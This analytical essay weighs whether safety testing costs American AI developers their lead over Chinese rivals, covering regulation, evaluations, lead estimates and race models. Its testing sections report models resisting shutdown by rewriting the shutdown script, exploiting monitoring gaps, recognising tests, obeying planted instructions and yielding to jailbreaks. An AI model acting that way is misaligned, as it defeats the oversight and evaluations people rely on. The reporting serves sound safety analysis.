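Under rules from 2023, Chinese developers must also pass a safety review before they offer a generative AI model to consumers, a burden their American rivals mostly lack. *LLM History Series* reports that these rules regulate what a model may output far more extensively than American or European rules do, but largely don't regulate training or model design. The government keeps a formal registry of AI services, and its assessments focus particularly on content that regulators want censored, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape*.

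A technical standard for these assessments, issued in 2024, lists 31 risks, including incitement against the state, ethnic discrimination and the exposure of trade secrets. A company has to show that at least 90% of a sample of its model's answers are acceptable. To pass, developers train their models towards the government's preferred values and add keyword filters, as ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* describes.

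A model could give perfect answers about Taiwan and still be able to help someone break into a bank, so passing the review is weak evidence that a model is safe in the sense that matters for the argument. The review still takes staff and can delay a launch. A Chinese company that runs only the tests the law requires therefore still has pre-release costs, but for a different kind of testing.

China does some enforcement. *China's Police Found Training-Data Problems at Over 60% of the AI Firms* (Faisal, 2026) reports that police inspected registered AI services across the country in 2026 and found problems with the sourcing, labelling or use of training data at more than 60% of the companies they visited. It also reports that more than 200 services failed to meet the national cybersecurity scheme. The police named no companies and didn't say how many they had inspected, so we can't tell how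 many companies the 60% represents. The inspections covered data and ordinary network security, and did not test what the models can do.

The Chinese government has started to take more interest in dangerous abilities. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that authorities began building a safety benchmark for large models in July 2026 to address fairly conventional concerns, such as data leaks and made-up answers. Version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September, explicitly added the risk of losing control of AI. The framework is a policy document and doesn't require developers to run any particular test. Officials have also announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI. If that law requires developers to test for the framework's concerns before launch, Chinese developers would have to do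 testing that is still mostly voluntary in the United States.

Chinese AI companies are therefore regulated, tightly on what a model may say and, so far, loosely on what it can do. Thorbecke suggests that China may tighten its rules on capabilities for reasons that have little to do with foreign opinion, since a government so concerned with control has little incentive to tolerate machines that escape it.

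### What outside testers have found

The most informative outside test of a Chinese model so far is Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). DeepSeek commissioned it for a fee that was agreed in advance and did not depend on the outcome. Concordia, a Chinese AI safety organisation, designed and ran the tests itself, and DeepSeek could not review, revise or veto the findings. These terms are good by industry standards, given that evaluators of American models complain about having to keep the companies happy.

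In one test, the model tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down. It did so 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them, ChinaTechNews reports. The 40% rate is the relevant one for anyone running a downloaded copy. Neither figure is a rate for everyday use, because testers design such situations to bring out the behaviour. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that there were also improvements, but that users could get past the safeguards.

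A month earlier, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) had reported similarly mixed results from a Chinese safety group. DeepSeek's latest model had stronger controls than earlier versions but could still disable shutdown software, exploit gaps in monitoring and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks.

However, Concordia assessed the model after its release. If the 0813 in the model's name is its release date, the assessment came out fifteen weeks later. The findings could help DeepSeek with its next model and may have influenced the policy it published a week after the assessment, but they came too late to stop people from downloading this model.

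CAISI's best-known tests of Chinese models date from September 2025, when it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks. In one set of tests, CAISI gave AI agents ordinary tasks in a simulated environment where it had planted malicious instructions. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on the American frontier models. When the testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

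CAISI is part of the American government, and its evaluation of DeepSeek reflects the rivalry with China. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the results as proof that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. One test measured how often models repeated the Chinese government's misleading claims, which is reasonable to measure but has little to do with hacking or weapons. Testing with a common jailbreak also favours developers that have already trained their models to resist it. Still, the choice of jailbreak alone can't explain a gap between 94% and 8%. Chinese testers, who have no reason to favour American companies, also found weak safeguards in a later DeepSeek model. The results can't show how much DeepSeek has improved, because CAISI and Concordia used different tests.

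American models also misbehave in tests, as OpenAI's trouble with Hugging Face showed. CAISI's numbers support a narrower claim, that DeepSeek's models in 2025 had much weaker protection against misuse and hijacking.

All these tests are less reliable if a model recognises that it is being tested. Neo Research, a research lab, found that in a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as American models (Chow, 2026, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*). DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. The true rate of behaviour such as shutdown resistance could therefore be higher than the measured rate. Chinese developers who start testing seriously now will face the same difficulty as their American rivals, and will need to spend more to get results they can trust.

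### Open-weight models that users have altered

No testing regime covers the copies of an open-weight model that users alter, so the premise that adversaries skip safety evaluations is true of the criminals among those users. How much that matters depends partly on how many people use such copies. Open-weight models in general are popular. In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese-built and open-weight, according to a Mozilla report that Hall cites in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*. Mozilla measured use by the amount of text processed, and its figure includes everybody who wants a cheap and adaptable model, so it doesn't show how many people run altered ones. Altered versions are easy to find, though, and public model libraries host thousands of them. People download them to write violent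 fiction, to do security research, or because they are tired of refusals, and nobody can tell from the number of downloads who had worse intentions.

Documented misuse goes back at least to 2023, when a seller on criminal forums offered WormGPT, a chatbot built on the open-weight model GPT-J, for writing fraudulent emails and malicious code. GPT-J was weak by present standards. Public accounts of criminals and state hackers misusing American companies' hosted models are more detailed, partly because those companies can monitor their own services and report what they catch. Nobody can monitor a model on a private computer in the same way. The shortage of documented cases is therefore poor evidence that altered models do little harm, though it doesn't suggest that they do a lot.

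Even if a developer tests a model with its refusals removed before publishing the weights, the tests may understate the danger. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, told Hall that much of the danger comes from the software around a model, which can turn a chatbot into an agent that runs code and works through a computer's files. A criminal group can build such software after the release, and it may be better than what the testers used.

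Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in the same article that restricting American developers is unlikely to stop malicious people elsewhere from getting comparable abilities once capable models are free to download. This is a strong argument against relying on American restrictions alone, but it depends on somebody publishing the weights of each stronger model. In the autumn of 2026, several of the Chinese developers most likely to do so began to withhold abilities, publish in stages or keep their best model closed. An altered model's abilities depend on the strongest weights that any developer in either country has released.

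## When a testing delay shrinks a lead

A release delay reduces a developer's time on the market, but its staff can still use the finished model, fix its faults and start training the next one. A development delay is worse for a company in a race because everything it builds afterwards is late too.

People who say that testing shrinks a lead often cite a delay in releasing models and draw a conclusion about a delay in developing them. Zuckerberg's month is a delay to releases, but the leadership he worries about depends largely on who can build the most capable models. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, quotes Anthropic's warning that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead." That is a fair worry about companies that stop developing, but it has little bearing on a company that holds back one model for a few weeks and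 continues its other work.

But the freedom to keep using an unreleased model also creates safety risks. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, points out that a thief can steal a model's weights before release, and that an employee can secretly misuse the model. A model with unintended goals could also sabotage research or copy itself off the company's computers. Testing just before release shrinks a lead the least, but it comes too late to prevent these harms. METR still wants companies to do it, and recommends that they at least test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use. This is sensible advice, though waiting for the results can hold up research, as it can with OpenAI's review before internal use.

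### A 30-day wait, worked through

The numbers in this example are invented. A careful developer is six months ahead of a rival and finishes a new generation of its model every 90 days. The rival improves at the same speed and releases each model as soon as it is finished. Neither company reacts to the other.

Suppose the developer must wait 30 days before each release but can start on the next generation immediately. The models it finishes on days 0, 90 and 180 come out on days 30, 120 and 210, so the public still gets a new model every 90 days. The lead in released models drops from six months to five when the rule begins, and it stays at five however many generations follow, because each wait overlaps with work on the next model.

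Suppose each generation has to pass a 30-day check before work on the next can begin. The cycle grows from 90 days to 120, so the developer completes about three generations a year instead of about four. It loses 30 days with every generation, and the rival catches up after six generations, or about two years.

| What the developer must do | Generations a year | After one year, time the rival needs to match its best finished model | After one year, time the rival needs to match its best released model |
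|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | About 4 | 6 months | 6 months |
| Wait 30 days before each release | About 4 | 6 months | 5 months |
| Pass a 30-day check before releasing a model or starting the next | About 3 | About 3 months | About 2 months |

We can convert days of delay into capability using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 30 days of progress is about 1.2 points. That is well within the uncertainty about any one model. For example, Epoch's 90% confidence interval for Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, is five points wide. The 30-day check between generations has a much larger effect, because it would cut the developer's progress from 14 points a year to 10.5, and a six-month lead is only about seven points.

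Real testing falls between these cases. If 25 of the 30 days overlap with other work and five delay the next model, the developer loses about 19 days a year. The number of days that delay the next model therefore matters far more than the total length of testing, but companies rarely publish that number.

### How long the lead is

Epoch AI and CAISI (2026) have made the most careful estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones. Epoch has also compared open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers do not release the weights.

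| Comparison | Estimated lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models behind American ones, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro behind the frontier, April 2026 | About 8 months | CAISI |
| The same model, on benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | About 2 months | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 behind the frontier, July 2026 | About 4½ months | Worked out from the scores of Epoch AI |
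| Open-weight models behind closed ones, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |

The Kimi K3 figure is based on when an American model first outscored K3. K3 scored 157.3 on July 16, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 158.6 on March 5. The uncertainty in K3's score alone would allow a lag of about three to seven months.

CAISI estimates an ability, θ, for each model and a difficulty, δ, for each task by finding the values that best fit the test results. It assumes that a model solves a task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), so a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI then compares the estimated abilities of American and Chinese models over time.

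The choice of benchmarks explains most of the gap between eight months and two. CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included some that were not public. On one of the non-public tests, in which a model rewrites software in a different programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a well-known public set of science questions, the scores were 90% and 96%. A test can't show much of a gap when every good model scores close to the maximum, and developers can tune their models to public tests.

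CAISI is a government body with an interest in an American lead, but its result holds up fairly well. On Epoch's index, V4 Pro scored just below GPT-5, which had come out more than eight months earlier. However, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days before V4 Pro, was only about five months behind. The estimated lead therefore varies by about three months depending on which Chinese model is measured, three times the delay that Zuckerberg warns about.

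Some widely reported figures make the lead look smaller than it is. According to The Next Web (2026), Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October. The 2.7% comes from Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points there and ByteDance's best model had 1,464. Arena's ratings, like chess ratings, have no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, no comparison between models would change, but the percentage gap would shrink to 1.6%. The 39-point difference means voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time, which is a small advantage but can't be converted into months.

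Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of front-end coding, or building the parts of a website that users see. The headline went too far, because on Epoch's broader index K3 was still five points behind Fable 5, which had come out five weeks earlier.

The lead over open-weight models matters most when the adversary is a criminal group. Epoch's four-month lead corresponded to a gap of eight points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The same gap in points can therefore equal four months or eight, depending on how fast the frontier was moving. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) discusses work on hacking ability by the UK AI Security Institute, which warned in July that "cyber defenders have a short window to prepare"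 before open-weight models match current frontier abilities.

All these estimates cover only models that outsiders can test. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, thinks the real gap may be widening because "the US has many models that they have not released," according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. Anthropic, for example, had built Mythos Preview by April 2026 but withheld it from general release. Delaying a release shortens the measured lead, so a company that tests for longer will appear to be losing ground even when it isn't.

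### Chips, money and people

Testing is probably one of the smaller influences on the lead. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. AI companies use most of their computing for experiments, so a company with a tenth of the chips learns more slowly which ideas work. American companies also pay junior researchers more, about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for the cost of living, the American salaries are still around twice as high.

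Chinese developers mostly agree about the shortage. Officials from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu warned in January 2026 that the Chinese industry lacked the resources to rival the American giants, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026). Kyle Chan, who testified to a House committee in April, attributed the shortage to American export controls on chips and limited capital.

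The United States tightened those controls on November 19, 2026, with a rule that restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Moonshot normally leaves six months between major releases. It expects that interval to reach a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The added six months or more would be at least six times the 30-day delay in the worked example, and it would come from slower development rather than testing. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible gap at up to nine months.

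These forecasts could easily be wrong, since they rest on unnamed sources and assume that the rule works. Chinese companies have also become good at building capable models with fewer resources. Zhipu released GLM-5.4 in late November with 750 billion parameters and says it matches models with two to three trillion.

A month's delay still shortens the public lead by a month, whatever happens to chips. But the comparison suggests that a government worried about the lead has much more to gain from its chip policy than from shortening safety tests, and it doesn't have to choose between the two. A month would matter more if the lead were smaller, because it is a much larger share of a two-month lead than of an eight-month one. Goldstein thinks the American advantage may be short-lived because it depends mainly on computing.

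### Followers who learn from the leader

In the worked example, the rival's progress doesn't depend on the developer's releases. In practice, followers learn from leaders, and a follower that needs the leader's model has to wait for it. If a fraction f of the leader's delay passes on to the follower, a delay of D days shortens the lead by (1 − f) × D days. A 30-day testing delay therefore shortens the lead by 15 days if f is one half, and doesn't shorten it if f is 1.

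Followers learn most directly through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents on the practice. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train one of Alibaba's models. They paid for each answer once and could then reuse it as often as they liked.

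How much distillation has narrowed the gap is disputed. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason. Two people who know how Chinese developers work said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Neither account is strong evidence, because the official was defending a crackdown and the developers would like credit for their own work.

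Epoch's analysis falls between the two. It weakly suggests that distillation lets a company reach similar ability with several times less computing, but Epoch doubts that this makes up for a tenfold shortage. Small models absorb only part of what a large one can do. DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5% on a hard science test. Of the Alibaba Qwen2.5 models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers, the largest scored 62.1% and the smallest 33.8%. Developers also still need their own large-scale trial-and-error training to make a model reason well in many settings.

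Fable 5 had been out for 37 days when Moonshot released Kimi K3. In *On Kimi K3 Its Capabilities and Related Discontents*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, argues that distillation from Claude was clearly part of K3's success, probably with Fable as the main source, but "clearly nothing close to the whole story." If he is right about the source, another 30 days of testing at Anthropic would have left Moonshot one week to collect and use Fable's answers, or forced it to release K3 later.

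Better evidence comes from Zhipu, which planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. One source told The Business Times that American safeguards against distillation were partly why. So losing access to American models seems to slow at least one important follower.

Followers also copy methods. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Once competitors see that a method works, they know where to put their effort, even if the leader publishes few details. A later release would have delayed that knowledge too. But researchers gossip and change jobs, so competitors can also learn about a method while the model is still in testing.

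A rival that steals a model's weights doesn't have to wait for the model's release. If it copies the finished model from the developer's servers during the 30 days of testing, it gets the model before paying customers do. In that case f is zero and the lead in ability largely disappears for reasons unrelated to the length of the tests, so good security protects the lead better than a quick release does.

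Two further things limit how much a later release slows followers. A Chinese developer can distil from whichever American model is available, so if Anthropic waits while OpenAI is selling an equally good model, Anthropic's delay hardly slows the follower. American companies are also getting better at stopping distillation. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) describes a joint mechanism that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have set up to prevent it. The better this works, the longer their lead should be, but the less a late release slows followers, since they could distil less from the model anyway.

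### When a late release does slow the leader

Delaying a release can slow development by reducing revenue. While the new model waits, customers keep paying for the old one, so the company loses only the new model's extra sales and the business of anyone who leaves. If those losses come to $300 million a month and the company spends half its revenue on computing, each month of delay leaves it $150 million less for chips. That is under 1% of the $25 billion to $75 billion that Astral Codex Ten expected a model such as GPT-6 to cost, so a month's delay would barely slow a company of OpenAI's size. A smaller company that needs a successful launch to raise its next round of investment could be in serious trouble.

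The delay also postpones feedback from users. In the worked example, the developer would normally have 90 days of public feedback on one model before finishing the next, and the delay reduces this to 60. Employees and a few trusted customers can find many of the same faults during the wait, but they won't use the model in as many odd ways as millions of strangers.

The most serious exception is AI that speeds up AI research. Goldstein reports Anthropic's claim that its typical engineer produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as two years earlier, and that AI wrote 80% of the company's code. Code is a poor measure of research progress, so the real gain is probably much smaller. Epoch expects the effect to grow over the next few years. It thinks the effect could widen the gap even if the difference in computing power stays the same, because the leading companies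 can run more copies of better models.

While a model waits for release, its developer can use it for research and competitors can't, so a release delay may even help the leader. But a test that keeps the developer's own staff from using the model shrinks the lead. If a new model would make research 20% faster, going 30 days without it sets the developer back by about six days of progress at the old speed. If the model would double the speed of research, the setback is 30 days of progress at the old speed.

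This makes METR's recommendation harder to follow just as it becomes more important. A model that can double the speed of research is well worth stealing, and it could do a lot of damage inside the company if it had bad aims. A developer could limit the loss by running a short check before its staff get the model and the longer tests later, before release. A five-day check would set the developer back by one day of progress in the first case and five in the second.

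## What race models and experiments show

The 30-day example assumed that neither company reacts to the other, but the most worrying version of the argument is about those reactions. In a race to the bottom, each competitor cuts safety because the others do, and all of them end up worse off. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter, lists such races among the things that make every other AI risk more likely and more severe. Researchers have studied these races using mathematical games, and in July 2026 two researchers reported an experiment in which people played such a game for money. The games can show when a careful developer has a reason to cut safety, but not how often companies do it.

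### Two teams and one prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model, extended by several later ones, in which teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's ability, c, is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the losers' precautions.

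A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose two teams have abilities of 1.2 and 0.9 out of a maximum of 1.5, and enmity is 1. The outcome depends on what the teams know.

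- If nobody knows any ability, even their own, each of the n teams chooses μ/(en), which is 1.5/2, or 0.75. The abler team wins, and the chance of disaster is 25%.
- If each team knows only its own ability, it chooses c/(en − e + 1), which here is c/2. The abler team chooses 0.6 and wins, with a 40% chance of disaster.
- If both abilities are public, the weaker team drops all its precautions and scores 0.9. The leader would lose if it chose a safety level above 0.3, which is the gap between the teams divided by enmity. The chance of disaster is 70%.

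Sharing information about abilities did a lot of harm here because the teams were close. It would have helped if their abilities had been 1.4 and 0.3. If each team knew only its own ability, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.7, leaving a 30% chance of disaster. If both abilities were public, the leader would see that its lead was larger than e and choose complete safety.

The table averages over all the abilities that the teams might have. In every row the maximum ability is 1.5.

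| Race | Nobody knows any ability | Each team knows its own | All abilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, enmity 1, precautions cost half as much speed | 0% | 15% | 30% |

Nobody knows the enmity between two AI companies on a scale from 0 to 1, so these percentages aren't forecasts. But the directions of the effects make sense. Less enmity always lowers the risk, and more teams usually raise it. The exception is when ability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. Extra teams then make it more likely that the winner is able enough to take precautions and still win.

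The last row matters most for testing. In the model, every precaution slows a team's development, so the results apply to delays in development, not release. If only five of 30 days of testing delay the next model, precautions slow the team a sixth as much as if all 30 did. For two enemy teams whose abilities are public, the chance of disaster then falls from 52% to about 11%. A company that runs its tests alongside other work therefore has much less reason to skip them.

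### Luck, desperate laggards and crowded markets

In that race, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In their model, a state whose score is ahead by d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−m × d)), where m measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if m is 1, and almost 100% if m is 30.

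When luck decides the race, cutting safety does little to improve the chance of winning, so a leader can take more precautions and a laggard has less reason to gamble. Luck also affects whether public information makes the race safer. In one example, with enmity at 0.9, public information is safer than private information when m, which sets how much a lead raises the chance of winning, is below 6, and riskier when m is above 6. At 6, a lead of 0.2 gives a 77% chance of winning. Below 6, public information is safer because the benefit of letting distant rivals relax outweighs the harm of alarming close ones.

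Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to catch up, then learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had only four missiles to its own 40. The case shows how a state that wrongly thinks it is behind can start a race, but it is weak evidence for the researchers' model because they chose it as an illustration.

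The same mistake is possible with AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that an American rush could provoke it to start. Public benchmarks give both countries some idea of the gap between them, though estimates of the gap for a single Chinese model have ranged from two to eight months. Small leads probably aren't very decisive now, because followers catch up within months. They would be more decisive if AI greatly sped up AI research.

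Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser can cause a disaster too, which seems closer to AI. Each side then gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. If both sides' precautions count equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither side knows its own or its rival's ability, the safety level they choose falls by up to 45%.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which competitors can wait. Two states learn about a technology over time, advancing by chance through three levels of knowledge. In each period, a state can wait, use the most powerful version it can build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. The technology is safe at the third level, but a state that waits to reach it may lose to the other.

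A laggard in this model holds back if enmity is moderate or its older technology is unlikely to win. It gambles if losing would be very bad and the older technology has a decent chance of winning. The leader may then hurry too, to finish before the laggard causes a disaster. If the laggard catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, so it may become more careful. A close race can therefore be safer than an uneven one, which is the opposite of what happened to the teams with abilities of 1.2 and 0.9. Both states always know the gap, so the model doesn't compare public with private information. But leaked knowledge could do harm by turning a laggard with almost no chance of winning into one capable enough to gamble.

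A second result is that a partial safety improvement can raise the overall risk. In one low-enmity example, both states always use their most powerful technology if the chance of disaster at each attempt is below about 17%. Above about 20%, both hold off, and they use only the weaker version if they draw level. Cutting the chance from 21% to 16% would therefore lead them to use the powerful version and raise the overall risk, though a much larger cut would lower it.

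*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Splitting the same total resources among more firms increases both the industry's speed and the chance that AGI is disastrous when it arrives. This happens even when no firm is far ahead or behind.

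Above a critical market size, the firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, presumably because a firm that stops doesn't stop the others. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI riskier or safer depends on whether the market is above or below that size. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan examines why the United States and China are accelerating AI development while acknowledging that the result could be catastrophic, even though standard investment theory predicts that governments would wait when uncertainty is extreme. Tan models this as a contest in which each side moves early for fear that the other will move first.

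### When each side prefers caution

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) divide the race into rounds in which each developer either pays for precautions or skips them and moves faster. A developer that skips precautions risks a setback only to itself, and one that skips them half the time runs half the risk of one that always does.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) used a two-player version of this race. A Safe choice moves a player one step, and an Unsafe choice moves it 1.5 steps. Each round, the players share four points of income in proportion to their speed, and a Safe player pays one point for precautions. Two Safe players earn one point each, and two Unsafe players earn two each. If they choose differently, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6.

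From the fifth round on, the race has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The player in front at the end gets 100 points, or each gets 50 if they tie. A winner may then suffer a setback that wipes out everything it earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe. With a maximum risk of 60%, a winner that chose Unsafe in half the rounds has a 30% chance of losing everything.

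An Unsafe player gains half a step per round on a Safe one, so a leader one step ahead can choose Safe for one more round and still be in front, but after two rounds the players might be level. A laggard risks nothing by choosing Unsafe unless it catches up, because only winners suffer setbacks.

The table gives a player's average total if both players stick to one policy for the whole race.

| Player's own policy | Rival is always Safe | Rival is always Unsafe |
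|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59 | 5 |
| Always Unsafe, maximum risk 40% | 73 | 41 |
| Always Unsafe, maximum risk 60% | 49 | 27 |

With a maximum risk of 40%, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by being Unsafe whatever its rival does, but both would do better if both were Safe. With a maximum risk of 60%, a player with a Safe rival gets 59 by staying Safe and only 49 by switching, though it would still do better being Unsafe if its rival were. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Each player prefers to be Safe if the other is, so reassurance can achieve much of what would require punishment in a prisoner's dilemma. In this example, a player should stay Safe if it thinks the chance of its rival being Unsafe is less than about one in three.

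*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post, applies the distinction to superintelligence, where a disaster would harm both sides. Let W be the value of winning, D the harm of a disaster and q the chance that the winner loses control of its AI. If the rival has stopped, building alone is worth (1 − q)W − qD, which is negative once q is above W/(W + D). If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, both sides prefer a joint halt once q is above 10%. The harm of losing the race doesn't appear in the formula, because a rival that has stopped can't win. But the greater that harm, the worse it is to stop in the mistaken belief that the rival has too, so verification still matters.

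But the stag hunt in the table exists only if players have to choose one policy for the whole race. A player that chooses Unsafe once against an always-Safe rival wins by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, that player has less than a 7% chance of a setback and earns about 103 points on average, far more than 59. Fernández Domingos and Han found that starting Safe and then copying the rival's last move is a stable policy when the maximum risk is 90%, but not when it is 60%. Small breaches are therefore a serious problem for any agreement if a tiny lead wins the whole prize.

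### The 2026 experiment

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people through Prolific, a platform for research participants, to play this race online in pairs. They told the players to act as companies in a technology race. Each player could see both players' previous choices, earnings, risk and positions. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and the 100-point prize was worth £2. The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 players.

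The researchers had registered two main hypotheses in advance, and both failed. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but players chose it 56.4% of the time at 90% and 55.8% at 60%. They also expected players' attitudes to risk to predict Unsafe choices, but found no such relationship when they measured those attitudes by offering a choice of six gambles.

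Players in the 10% group chose Unsafe more often, 64% of the time. However, the researchers added this group after seeing how the other groups behaved, and 69% of its players were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. In regressions that controlled for nationality, age and sex, the difference in Unsafe choices was not statistically significant.

The results that support a race to the bottom come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after the main hypotheses had failed. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if a rival had chosen it in the previous round. For a player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, that raises the probability to about 65%. This is the best-supported of the exploratory findings, and it fits many earlier experiments in which people copied a partner's last move. But in the type of model the researchers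 had registered in advance, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057).

The evidence on falling behind is weaker, although it gives the paper its title. After a round in which both players had been Safe, each step a player was behind was associated with about one-third higher odds of an Unsafe choice. The p-value was 0.048 when the regression included the player's first choice and 0.113 when it didn't. After a round in which the player had been Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimate had the opposite sign. The analysis can't establish that one choice caused the next, since each depended on everything that had happened before.

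The risk in the experiment fell only on the player who took it. An AI company bears only part of the harm that its unsafe model does, so it has less reason to be careful than these players had. But a company also has a reputation, regulators and employees who may object, and it can lose much more than the few pounds the players had at stake. Every player also had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much more careful people would have been without one. It is decent evidence that people in a simple race respond to each other's recklessness, but much weaker evidence about how AI companies behave.

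### Could optional safety measures favour reckless companies?

Competition could also put a more reckless company in the lead even if no company lowers its standards. In the domestic version of the argument, reckless companies attract more investment and outgrow cautious ones. An optional safety measure could widen the gap, because only the cautious companies would adopt it and slow down. Their faster rivals would then have better models to help with research. The measure could make the world more dangerous even if it made each cautious company safer, because those companies would matter less.

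Whether this happens depends on how much the measure slows development. Suppose a cautious and a reckless company start out even, and each normally gains 14 points a year on Epoch's index, with a standard deviation of two points due to luck. The chance of disaster is 20% if the reckless company leads after a year. If the cautious one leads, the chance is 10% without the measure and 5% with it. Apart from the 14 points, these numbers are made up. The two delays, taken from the earlier example, are from testing that mostly overlaps with other work and from a 30-day check before each new generation.

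| What the measure costs the cautious company | Chance that it leads after a year | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| It does not adopt the measure | 50% | 15% |
| 0.7 points a year (mostly overlapping tests) | 40% | 14% |
| 3.5 points a year (a 30-day check for each generation) | 11% | 18% |

The measure that takes less development time helps, but the other does harm. The break-even point is about 32 days of lost development a year, at which the cautious company still leads a third of the time. The lost days add up over several years, so a measure that helps in the first year could do harm later.

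The example also assumes that only the leader can cause a disaster. If the company in second place can cause one too, making it safer is useful even when it has fallen behind. A lagging company can probably cause many of the harms discussed so far, such as break-ins during testing and criminals' use of open-weight models. The selection argument is therefore weaker for these harms than for a single decisive breakthrough.

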